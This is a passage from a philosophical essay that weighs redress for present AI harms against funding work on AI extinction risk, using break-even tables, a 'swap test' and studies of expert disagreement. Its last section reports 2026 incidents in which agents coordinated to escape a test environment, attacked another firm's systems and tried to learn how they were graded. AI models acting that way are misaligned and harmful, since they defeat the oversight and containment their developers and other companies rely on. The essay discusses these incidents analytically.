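They propose considering extinction risk alongside other urgent problems. In a shorter piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, they call for "AI justice" and for working with people left behind by the move to an AI-centred society. In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach raise the related question of who must make sacrifices for the future and who gets to decide. They suspect that some investors promote distant dangers so that the public will put up with present ones. The distant dangers might be real even if Kaspersen and Wallach are right about the investors' motives.

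### What a count of papers can show

In November 2026, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gave the critics some figures. The study collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences, seven on machine learning, language processing or AI generally, and three on AI ethics. A language model sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. A second version of the model then read the 8,374 safety and ethics candidates more closely, removed those in which safety or ethics was a side issue, and recorded the harms, evidence and communities mentioned in each remaining abstract.

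| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number confirmed | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 papers |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, which stayed between 5% and 7%. Only eight safety papers mention race. Silva and Oduro treat work on control, scheming and deception, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and biological risk as research on catastrophic risk, and just 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about any of these topics.

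The zero depends heavily on how Silva and Oduro define the two fields. They class most work on social bias in language models as ethics, and they accept that this sorting partly explains the absence of race from safety research. Counting how often safety papers mention race does not fully avoid the problem, because the count still depends on which papers they class as safety. Their vocabulary test is better. Of 254 papers from both fields that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in safety terms.

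Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that AI safety should mean preventing or reducing any harm from AI, including bias, and that we should judge each project on its merits. By their definition, many of the 77 papers that name Black communities would be safety papers. The number of safety papers naming Black communities would then no longer be zero, even though nobody would have done anything more for Black people.

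The 1.3% is also a low estimate. Silva and Oduro put more than 1,100 papers in the categories of interpretability (how models work inside) and training models to follow human intentions, and many researchers in those fields hope to prevent catastrophes. Their sample leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers also publish. Even so, research specifically about catastrophes is too rare at these conferences to have crowded out much else. Ethics papers that focus on race increased from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025.

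Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The counts cannot establish this, because a researcher studying a danger to everyone has little reason to name a particular community. They also do not measure funding or show who benefits from the research or who owes redress.

Several papers in the sample found that toxic-language filters and some alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A developer that uses such methods is causing this harm through its own safety measures. It has a duty to stop the harm and repair it, even if the measures may save other lives.

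### Four agents with different duties

The Dutch and Australian governments have the clearest duties, because they ran the schemes and took the money. A finance ministry should treat redress for the victims like interest on government bonds, as money already committed before it ranks its priorities. Governments must also protect their residents from disasters, and could spend most of the remaining money on that.

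A company that only uses AI is in a different position. Suppose a chain of shops screens job applicants with software that marks down anyone over 50. The chain owes those applicants a fresh review and perhaps compensation, and it cannot leave this to the software's supplier, because it made the decisions itself. Few companies like this can do much about extinction risk. For the chain, redress comes first, however likely its directors think extinction is, though directors who are worried can donate from their own salaries to reduce the risk.

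AI developers can have a duty to redress harm they have already caused as well as a duty to prevent future harm. According to Silva and Oduro, most of the safety frameworks that leading developers publish, with the exception of NVIDIA's and Cohere's, set thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination. Setting thresholds for future dangers does not fulfil a developer's duty to people it has already injured.

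Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers is an example of redress to known claimants. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that training AI on books could be fair use, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from pirated copies. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). That was about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees.

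If each payment added 0.1 points to someone's lifetime well-being, the total would be 48,000 points. Spending the money on safety would do more good if it cut extinction risk by more than 1 in 5 million. Anthropic might well have believed it could achieve that, but this belief would not have answered the authors' claim to redress. A best-selling novelist's claim is as good as a struggling poet's, so we cannot explain redress as priority for the worse off.

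The settlement also shows how much redress depends on being able to prove a claim. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, many of them duplicates, but a book qualified only if someone had registered its US copyright in time. Data workers in Kenya have no similar register they could use to prove their claims.

A foundation with no part in the wrong owes the 1,000 people no repair. If it pays them, it is helping them and may also be relieving the state of a debt. It could often do more by getting the state to pay. Redress for 1,000 people costs €30 million at the Dutch minimum. Suppose spending €3 million on lawyers and investigators gives a 50% chance that the government will compensate 1,000 people. For €30 million, the foundation could support ten such cases, with an expected gain of 50,000 points instead of 10,000. The break-even reduction then rises from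 1 in 24 million to 1 in 4.8 million. This change is about as large as the one the steeper priority weight, −1/*w*, produced when judged ex post, and it requires no special weight for anyone.

Some funders have closer ties to AI developers. A foundation whose endowment consists of shares in a developer has profited from whatever that developer did to authors and data workers. On Young's account, the foundation probably shares responsibility for changing the industry, and a stricter view might require it to give back some of the profit.

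### Extinction risk as an injustice

People who might die in an extinction could also claim to be victims of injustice. A few companies are building systems that some of their own researchers think might kill everyone, and hardly any of the 8 billion people exposed to that danger have agreed to it.

A risk can wrong someone even if no harm follows. If a man points a revolver with one bullet at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber, the neighbour is unharmed but has a serious complaint. Other risks are acceptable without everyone's consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but nearly everyone benefits from roads, and the law requires drivers to take care and carry insurance. Extinction risk from AI could resemble either case, depending on its size, the precautions taken and who benefits. A company that adds a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction while helping to cure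 diseases has a fair defence, but a 1 in 1,000 chance means 8 million deaths in expectation, and the company's shareholders may receive much of the profit.

The comparison with roads fails because extinction can't be insured against. We tolerate many dangerous activities partly because whoever causes the damage can pay for it afterwards. If AI kills everyone, no claimants, courts or companies will be left. Anyone who values redress therefore has a reason to demand more precaution where redress would be impossible.

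Young's account of structural injustice partly fits this case too. An AI developer may say it must keep up with its rivals, much as a factory owner says raising wages would mean losing orders, and the resulting race could endanger billions of people while making a few rich. But extinction would kill those few as well, whereas the structural injustices Young describes benefit some people while harming others.

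Defenders of present victims can reply that people who have been wronged have a stronger claim than people who have only been put at risk. The Dutch parents have already lost money, homes and years of their lives. The 8 billion may never lose anything, and if no disaster comes, it is hard to say what compensation anyone would owe them. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light owes damages if they injure a cyclist, but not if they hit nobody.

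This reply is right about compensation, but a developer that reduces an unjustified risk is stopping a wrong, and stopping a wrong usually comes before repairing it. A driver who has hit a cyclist and is still speeding towards a crowd should brake before working out the damages. A developer that is endangering everyone therefore cannot put off safety until it has paid compensation. It can usually do both, since it does not have to fund safety with the money it owes authors.

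A funder that commits neither wrong has to decide how much more a point matters when it repairs or prevents someone else's injustice. If it counts such a point ten times and only redress qualifies, the break-even reduction rises from 1 in 24 million to 1 in 2.4 million. If preventing extinction also qualifies, both options get the same weight and the figure stays at 1 in 24 million. If a risked wrong gets half the weight of one already done, the figure is 1 in 12 million. Giving redress extra weight therefore affects the funder's ranking much less if extinction risk is itself an injustice.

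### A constraint, a weight or a reserved share

If redress were an absolute duty for everyone, the funder would have to choose option P no matter how much option X reduced extinction risk. Few people could accept that. If extinction were certain without option X, the 1,000 people would receive compensation under option P and then die. Most of us would let even a wrongdoer delay redress in an emergency. For example, if the careless builder needed the money for the wall to get an injured child to hospital, the neighbour could wait.

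Giving structural injustice absolute priority would be even harder to accept, because such injustices are continuing and there might never be money for anything else. An absolute ban on committing new injustices is more plausible. A developer may not cheat data workers to pay for safety research, and a tax office may not invent debts for that purpose. Jecker and colleagues' worry about sacrificing people's rights concerns such new injustices. But the ban does not help the funder choose, since neither option requires the funder to wrong anyone.

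A heavy weight lets redress win against moderate benefits and lose against very large ones. If extinction risk does not count as an injustice, the uninvolved funder gets these results:

| How much a point of redress counts | Cut in extinction risk above which option X wins |
|---|---|
| The same as any other point | 1 in 24 million |
| 10 times as much | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 100 times as much | 1 in 240,000 |
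| 10,000 times as much | 1 in 2,400 |
| Absolute priority | None |

We can test these weights on a case without AI. A funder who uses a weight of 100 would compensate one wrongly penalised parent rather than give the same help to each of 99 parents who had lost as much in a flood. A weight of two or three is far easier to defend, though some people will think injustice matters enough to justify 100. A weight also poorly describes the wrongdoer's own duty. Even at a weight of 100, a government that had wrongly taken money from 1,000 people could keep it whenever spending the same sum would cut extinction risk by more than 1 in 240,000.

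The remaining possibility is to reserve a share of the budget for redress and spend the rest wherever it does most good. Suppose a foundation has €300 million, enough for ten grants of €30 million, and reserves a fifth of it. If each grant for option X would cut extinction risk by 1 in a million, spending everything on option X would be worth 2.4 million points. With the reserve, the foundation compensates 2,000 people and makes eight grants for option X, for a total of 1.94 million points, about 19% less. If each grant would cut the risk by only 1 in 100 million, redress would do more good than option X, and the foundation could spend the whole budget on it.

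Reserving a share limits what the foundation loses if it has misjudged the importance of redress, and it doesn't require deciding exactly how much weight redress deserves. But the size of the share is arbitrary, and the rule cannot settle a choice between two options that would each use all the money. It also suits only funders who are free to choose how much to give. If a government owes its victims two fifths of a department's budget, reserving one fifth leaves half the debt unpaid.

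## Telling whether a disputed ranking rests on values or on facts

Two trustees of a foundation may disagree about the funder's choice because one gives more weight to repairing an injustice, or because one thinks extinction is less likely. New evidence could settle only the second disagreement. People are often unsure which kind of reason their own ranking rests on, because someone who has both kinds seldom has to consider whether the ranking would hold with only one.

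### The swap test

One way to tell whether a disputed ranking rests on values or on facts is to keep a person's factual beliefs, replace their values with their opponent's, and see whether the ranking changes. The second step is to restore their values, replace their factual beliefs with their opponent's, and check the ranking again.

In the funder's choice, the key fact is how much €30 million spent on option X would cut extinction risk. This depends on the total risk and the share of it that the money removes. For the total, we can use the estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which were 20% from worried experts and 0.12% from sceptics, although these cover the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. For the share, we assume that a grant removes 1/100,000 of the risk, whatever its size, so a thousand grants would remove 1%. This share is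 invented. The grant would then cut extinction risk by 1 in 500,000 if the worried experts are right, and by about 1 in 83 million if the sceptics are.

The table lists the break-even reductions from earlier sections next to these cuts. The third column gives the total risk at which one such grant would just reach the break-even reduction.

| What the funder values | Break-even reduction | Total risk above which option X wins | Choice at 0.12% | Choice at 20% |
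|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible future people count (100 trillion expected) | 1 in 700 billion | 0.000014% | X | X |
| Possible future people count, at 1% confidence | 1 in 7 billion | 0.0014% | X | X |
| Every living person's points count equally | 1 in 24 million | 0.42% | P | X |
| Known victims' points count double | 1 in 12 million | 0.83% | P | X |
| Priority for the worse off (ln *w*, ex post) | 1 in 11 million | 0.91% | P | X |
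| Steeper priority (−1/*w*, ex ante) | 1 in 2.9 million | 3.4% | P | X |
| Redress counts 10 times | 1 in 2.4 million | 4.2% | P | X |
| Redress counts 100 times | 1 in 240,000 | 42% | P | P |
| Concentrated gains count for more (*k* = 1.5) | 1 in 120,000 | 83% | P | P |
| Concentrated gains count for much more (*k* = 2) | 1 in 8,500 | None | P | P |
| Claims count if a thousandth as strong as the strongest | 1 in 3,000 | None | P | P |
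| Claims count if a tenth as strong as the strongest | 1 in 30 | None | P | P |
| No adding up of claims | 1 in 3 | None | P | P |
| Redress has absolute priority | None | None | P | P |

*Option P is redress for 1,000 people, and option X is a cut in extinction risk. "None" means that one grant would not be enough even if extinction were otherwise certain.*

The two groups' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about 167. Giving priority to the worse off changes the break-even reduction by a much smaller factor, but counting possible future people or refusing to add up different people's claims changes it by a much larger one.

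In five rows, from equal counting to a tenfold weight on redress, the choice depends on which group is right about the risk. Two people whose values match different rows of these five would agree with each other if the risk were 0.12% or 20%. Their values would lead them to different choices only if the risk were between about 0.4% and 4%.

Now suppose that Tom counts every living person's points equally, thinks the risk is 20% and chooses option X, while Nadia chooses option P. They could have come to disagree in several ways:

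- Nadia thinks the risk is 0.12% and gives steep priority to the worse off. With Tom's values she would still choose P, because 0.12% is below the 0.42% at which someone with those values switches. With Tom's probability she would choose X. Her ranking rests on facts.
- Nadia agrees that the risk is 20% but counts redress 100 times. They have no facts to swap, and with Tom's values she would choose X. Her ranking rests on values.
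- Nadia thinks the risk is 0.12% and refuses to add up claims. Neither swap changes her choice, so Tom would have to persuade her about both.
- Nadia counts living people's points equally and thinks the risk is 0.12%, but Tom now counts possible future people as well. Either swap would move her to X, so Tom need only persuade her about one of them.

We need to run the test on both people because one ranking can be much more secure than the other. If Nadia refuses to add up claims, she keeps her choice after either swap, but Tom would give up his if he adopted either her values or her probability. If Tom counts possible future people, he, rather than Nadia, keeps his choice after either swap.

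The share of the risk that money can remove is a separate fact from the probability of extinction, and people argue about it less. If a grant removed only one part in a million of the risk, every percentage in the third column would be ten times as high. Someone who counts living people equally would then need a risk of 4.2% to choose X. So two trustees who agree on values and on the probability of extinction can still rank the options differently if one of them doubts that AI safety research achieves much.

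Pooling grants can also change the result for anyone who accepts partial aggregation. If the total risk is 20%, a thousand grants would cut it by 0.2 percentage points. That reduction is large enough to matter to people who count claims a thousandth as strong as the strongest, so their choice would then depend on the probability.

Some people also disagree about how to act when they don't know the facts. The AI Futures Project criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for giving speculative risks lower priority as a class. A funder who follows such a rule might ignore extinction risk whether a forecaster put it at 0.12% or at 20%, until some event made the danger less speculative. The ranking would then stay the same when we swapped the probability, and we might wrongly conclude that the funder cared little about extinction. We can avoid that mistake by asking what evidence would make the funder take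 a forecast seriously.

### Asking each side about the other's probability

During an argument, people can more easily answer the question "Would you keep your ranking if the other side's probability were right?" than work through a table.

Someone who puts redress first can answer the question by supposing that the risk is 20%, in which case the grant for option X would save 16,000 living people in expectation. If they would still choose redress for 1,000, they hold a strong view about injustice, concentration or aggregation, and further argument about the probability is pointless. Someone who puts extinction first can suppose instead that the risk is 0.12%. The grant would then save 96 people in expectation, worth 2,880 points at 30 points each, against 10,000 for redress. If they would still choose option X, they are probably counting possible future people.

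People often reply that the risk isn't 20%, but that doesn't answer the question. A follow-up question is what probability would make them change their ranking. Someone who says 4% has roughly the values of a funder who counts redress ten times, if they also accept our assumption about what a grant achieves. Someone who says no probability would be high enough should explain why, since the reason might be a duty of redress or a belief that the money would make no difference to the risk.

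The answers can be misleading. Someone who thinks a 20% risk is absurdly high can promise to switch at that level without ever expecting to do so. A change in the probability can also properly change how someone applies their values. For example, a believer in redress may see a 20% risk, but not a tiny one, as an injustice to everyone alive. They could switch to option X at 20% and still be following the same principle.

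### What divides forecasters

The 20% and 0.12% come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, which the journal Risk Analysis published in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 with 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the other two were experts on the subject. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

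For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The two groups' forecasts hardly converged, with the sceptics' median rising from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's falling from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they had heard during the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

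The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of this kind would sway them. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to one of their top questions would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair by only about 1.2 points.

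Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow:

- how long AI would take to become far more capable than humans at everything relevant
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI
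- how well society would respond to the danger

The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450.

In their forecasts, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the example of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and they put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. A commenter on the project's summary suggests that the worried participants may have had to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why history is a poor guide.

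The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This question covered more kinds of disaster as well as more time, so the groups did not agree about extinction itself. The closer forecasts also have limited bearing on priorities. A catastrophe in 2600 would kill nobody alive today, so a funder who counts only people now living can accept the 30% and still choose redress. A longtermist would care about that catastrophe almost as much as about one in 2050.

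Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the dispute: participants had not engaged properly, or they differed in what they expected by 2030, in what they expected in the long run, or in their general views of the world. They did not test whether participants had different values, and the forecasts could hardly have shown this, since a utilitarian and someone who refuses to add up different people's claims can both put the risk at 20%. The project explains why people give different probabilities, which is only part of why they rank the two problems differently.

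### What divides podcast guests

In *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for values in what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and to sort these into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations (claims about what is desirable).

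The models then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and looked for premises that contradicted each other. A disagreement counted as a root if it did not follow from another disagreement. For existential risk, the models found 12,761 root disagreements across 7,526 conflicting pairs of arguments.

| Type of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
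|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

*Average share of root disagreements, leaving out definitions. Brackets give the share we would expect if people disagreed about each type of premise as often as they used it. The study gives the evaluative figure for companionship as a share of all disagreements.*

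Guests who disagreed about existential risk therefore argued mainly about how AI works and what will happen. Value judgments accounted for a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. In a typical case, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a system that keeps modifying itself.

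The argument over AI companions is different because it involves a disagreement about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, told Fridman that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but he valued real human contact more highly and questioned whether feeling better with an artificial partner is the same good. More data on loneliness would not settle that question. However, the percentages are limited evidence that companionship differs from the other topics, because only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions concerned it and its excess of evaluative disagreements, 7.8 percentage points, is not statistically significant.

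One of the pairs on jobs comes closest to a dispute about justice. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagreed about two causal questions, whether the gains would spread and whether the labour market would correct itself. They also disagreed about whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action for the people it harms. Evidence could narrow the first two disagreements but not the last.

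Speakers often leave their values unstated. In this study, the models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises, compared with about a tenth of the factual ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests the extraction was reliable. Koçak and colleagues also point out that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion, that causal beliefs and forecasts drive the dispute. That is weaker support than it appears, because the collaboration asked participants for probabilities, which gave them little chance to express their values.

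A more serious limitation for our purposes is that the study compares optimists with pessimists on one topic at a time. If Nadia and Tom both think the risk is 20%, they are both pessimists about existential risk, so the method would never pair them, even though they would spend the foundation's money differently. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction is unacceptable, but we can't tell from this whether either would let a wrongly accused family wait for compensation to prevent extinction.

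Neither study drew its participants from people who rank present AI harms first on grounds of justice. There are probably few such people among the superforecasters, experts recommended by effective altruists, and technology podcast guests who took part. The studies give good reason to think that disputes about the size of extinction risk are mostly factual, but they do not measure how much people's values explain how they rank that risk against present harms.

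### AI ethics and AI safety researchers

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the stereotypes that formed after the open letter calling for a pause: an "Ethics" camp concerned with bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and an "Alignment" camp concerned with extinction. According to the essay, the main difference between the two research communities is arguably how likely each thinks it is that AI will get out of control. Alignment researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, whereas ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. The essay traces several other disagreements to this one, including those over urgency, resources and how strict regulation should be.

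On that account, swapping the probabilities would remove much of the dispute, but some of the complaints the essay collects are about values. Ethics researchers accuse the other camp of caring about a harm only when it threatens the majority, while algorithms do most damage to minorities. This objection concerns how the other camp weighs harms to different people, so it would remain even if the two camps agreed on the probabilities. Alignment researchers compare work on algorithmic harms to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. That comparison combines a forecast that the ship is likely to sink soon with a value judgment that passengers' comfort hardly matters if it does.

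The essay draws on published arguments and on what its authors heard from people in both camps, not on a survey. It omits some references to protect individuals, so parts of it are hard to check. It also stresses that many researchers fit neither stereotype. Someone may, for instance, take uncontrollable AI seriously and also think that companies profit from talk of extinction.

Surveys of AI researchers as a whole are less useful here. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. These figures don't separate ethics researchers from safety researchers. Someone who wants more safety research may also want more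 redress, or may consider bias a safety problem.

A better survey would ask members of both communities to make the funder's choice at several stated probabilities of extinction, such as 0.1%, 1% and 20%, and would tell them what each grant achieves. If both groups switched from funding redress to funding work on extinction risk at about the same probability, their dispute would be about facts. If safety researchers switched at 0.4% and ethics researchers never did, it would be about values.

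### Whether the events of 2026 changed anyone's ranking

The events of 2026 provide a rough test, because the evidence about AI changed a great deal in a few months while people's values presumably did not. In July, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of agents in a test environment. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) says that the agents had coordinated over several months to break out, and then attacked the computer systems of another AI firm, Hugging Face. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, there were hundreds of agents, and they were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

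In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Google disclosed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

These incidents resemble the real demonstrations that sceptics said in 2023 would change their minds, although breaking out of a test falls short of resisting shutdown. Someone who ranked present harms first only because loss of control seemed far-fetched should now be less sure of that ranking, but someone who did so on grounds of redress could raise their estimate of the danger and keep the ranking. If people say their ranking has not changed, we also need to know why, because they may think the incidents have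 little to do with extinction.

Several people inside the field became more alarmed. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, wondered "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Gioino's *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026) describes a New York City Council hearing on 5 October at which former insiders said humanity was more likely than not to lose control, while the companies could not say how large the risk was. None of these statements compares the danger or the pace of development with present harms such as wrongful accusations or exploited labour.

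Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds about some of the facts. In a September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs. A year later they wrote that control is not a solved problem and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They had also argued that risks arise when people deploy AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Kapoor and Narayanan now concede that they paid too little attention to what can go wrong before release.

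They now rank some of these dangers higher. They think agents may soon make large-scale cyberattacks possible, call for urgent action, and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and prefer to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each. They also think the incidents support their view that dangers will emerge gradually. The agents were bad at hiding their tracks, and the public found out and reacted fiercely while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm. They give factual reasons both for what they changed and for what they kept, so another year of incidents could shift their ranking further, or a quiet year could shift it back.

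Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known justice critics, dismissed the latest warnings in an interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. Gebru called them "the same old, same old" with more money behind them, and said that "magical machine gods don't exist". Gebru also suggested that the companies were exaggerating because they wanted defence contracts and were preparing to sell shares to the public. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called the extinction claims overblown and accused executives of lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing law.

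Most of these are factual claims. If Gebru is wrong about what AI can become, this part of the case for ranking extinction risk second fails. The claim about motives is weak evidence about the risk. Alexander points out that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Karpf, a critic of the industry, accepts in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the insiders believe what they say, but sees no reason for the rest of us to believe them. That is a better objection, because sincere people can be wrong, but it does not explain away the attack on Hugging Face.

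Moskovitz (2026) quotes Gebru asking in WIRED, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls down, we ask who built it so badly, not whether the bridge was ethical. This comparison is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents, whatever we think of the agents' intentions, but it gives no reason to think a collapse is unlikely.

Gebru's account of a 2015 conversation with Elon Musk also raises a question of value. She asked whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human, whereas AI could. He was relying on the difference between killing very many people and killing everyone. Parfit thought that difference enormous, but most people in the 2019 experiments did not. Someone could accept Musk's forecast and still prioritize climate change because its victims are poorer and others have wronged them.

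We therefore cannot tell from Gebru's disbelief in machine gods how much the ranking depends on that disbelief. Gebru may be like the Nadia who thinks the risk is 0.12% and also refuses to add up claims, and who would choose redress for either reason alone. Such a person can answer a journalist's question about extinction without mentioning values, because the factual answer is shorter and is enough to support the ranking. We could find out by asking what Gebru would put first if the worried experts' 20% were right.
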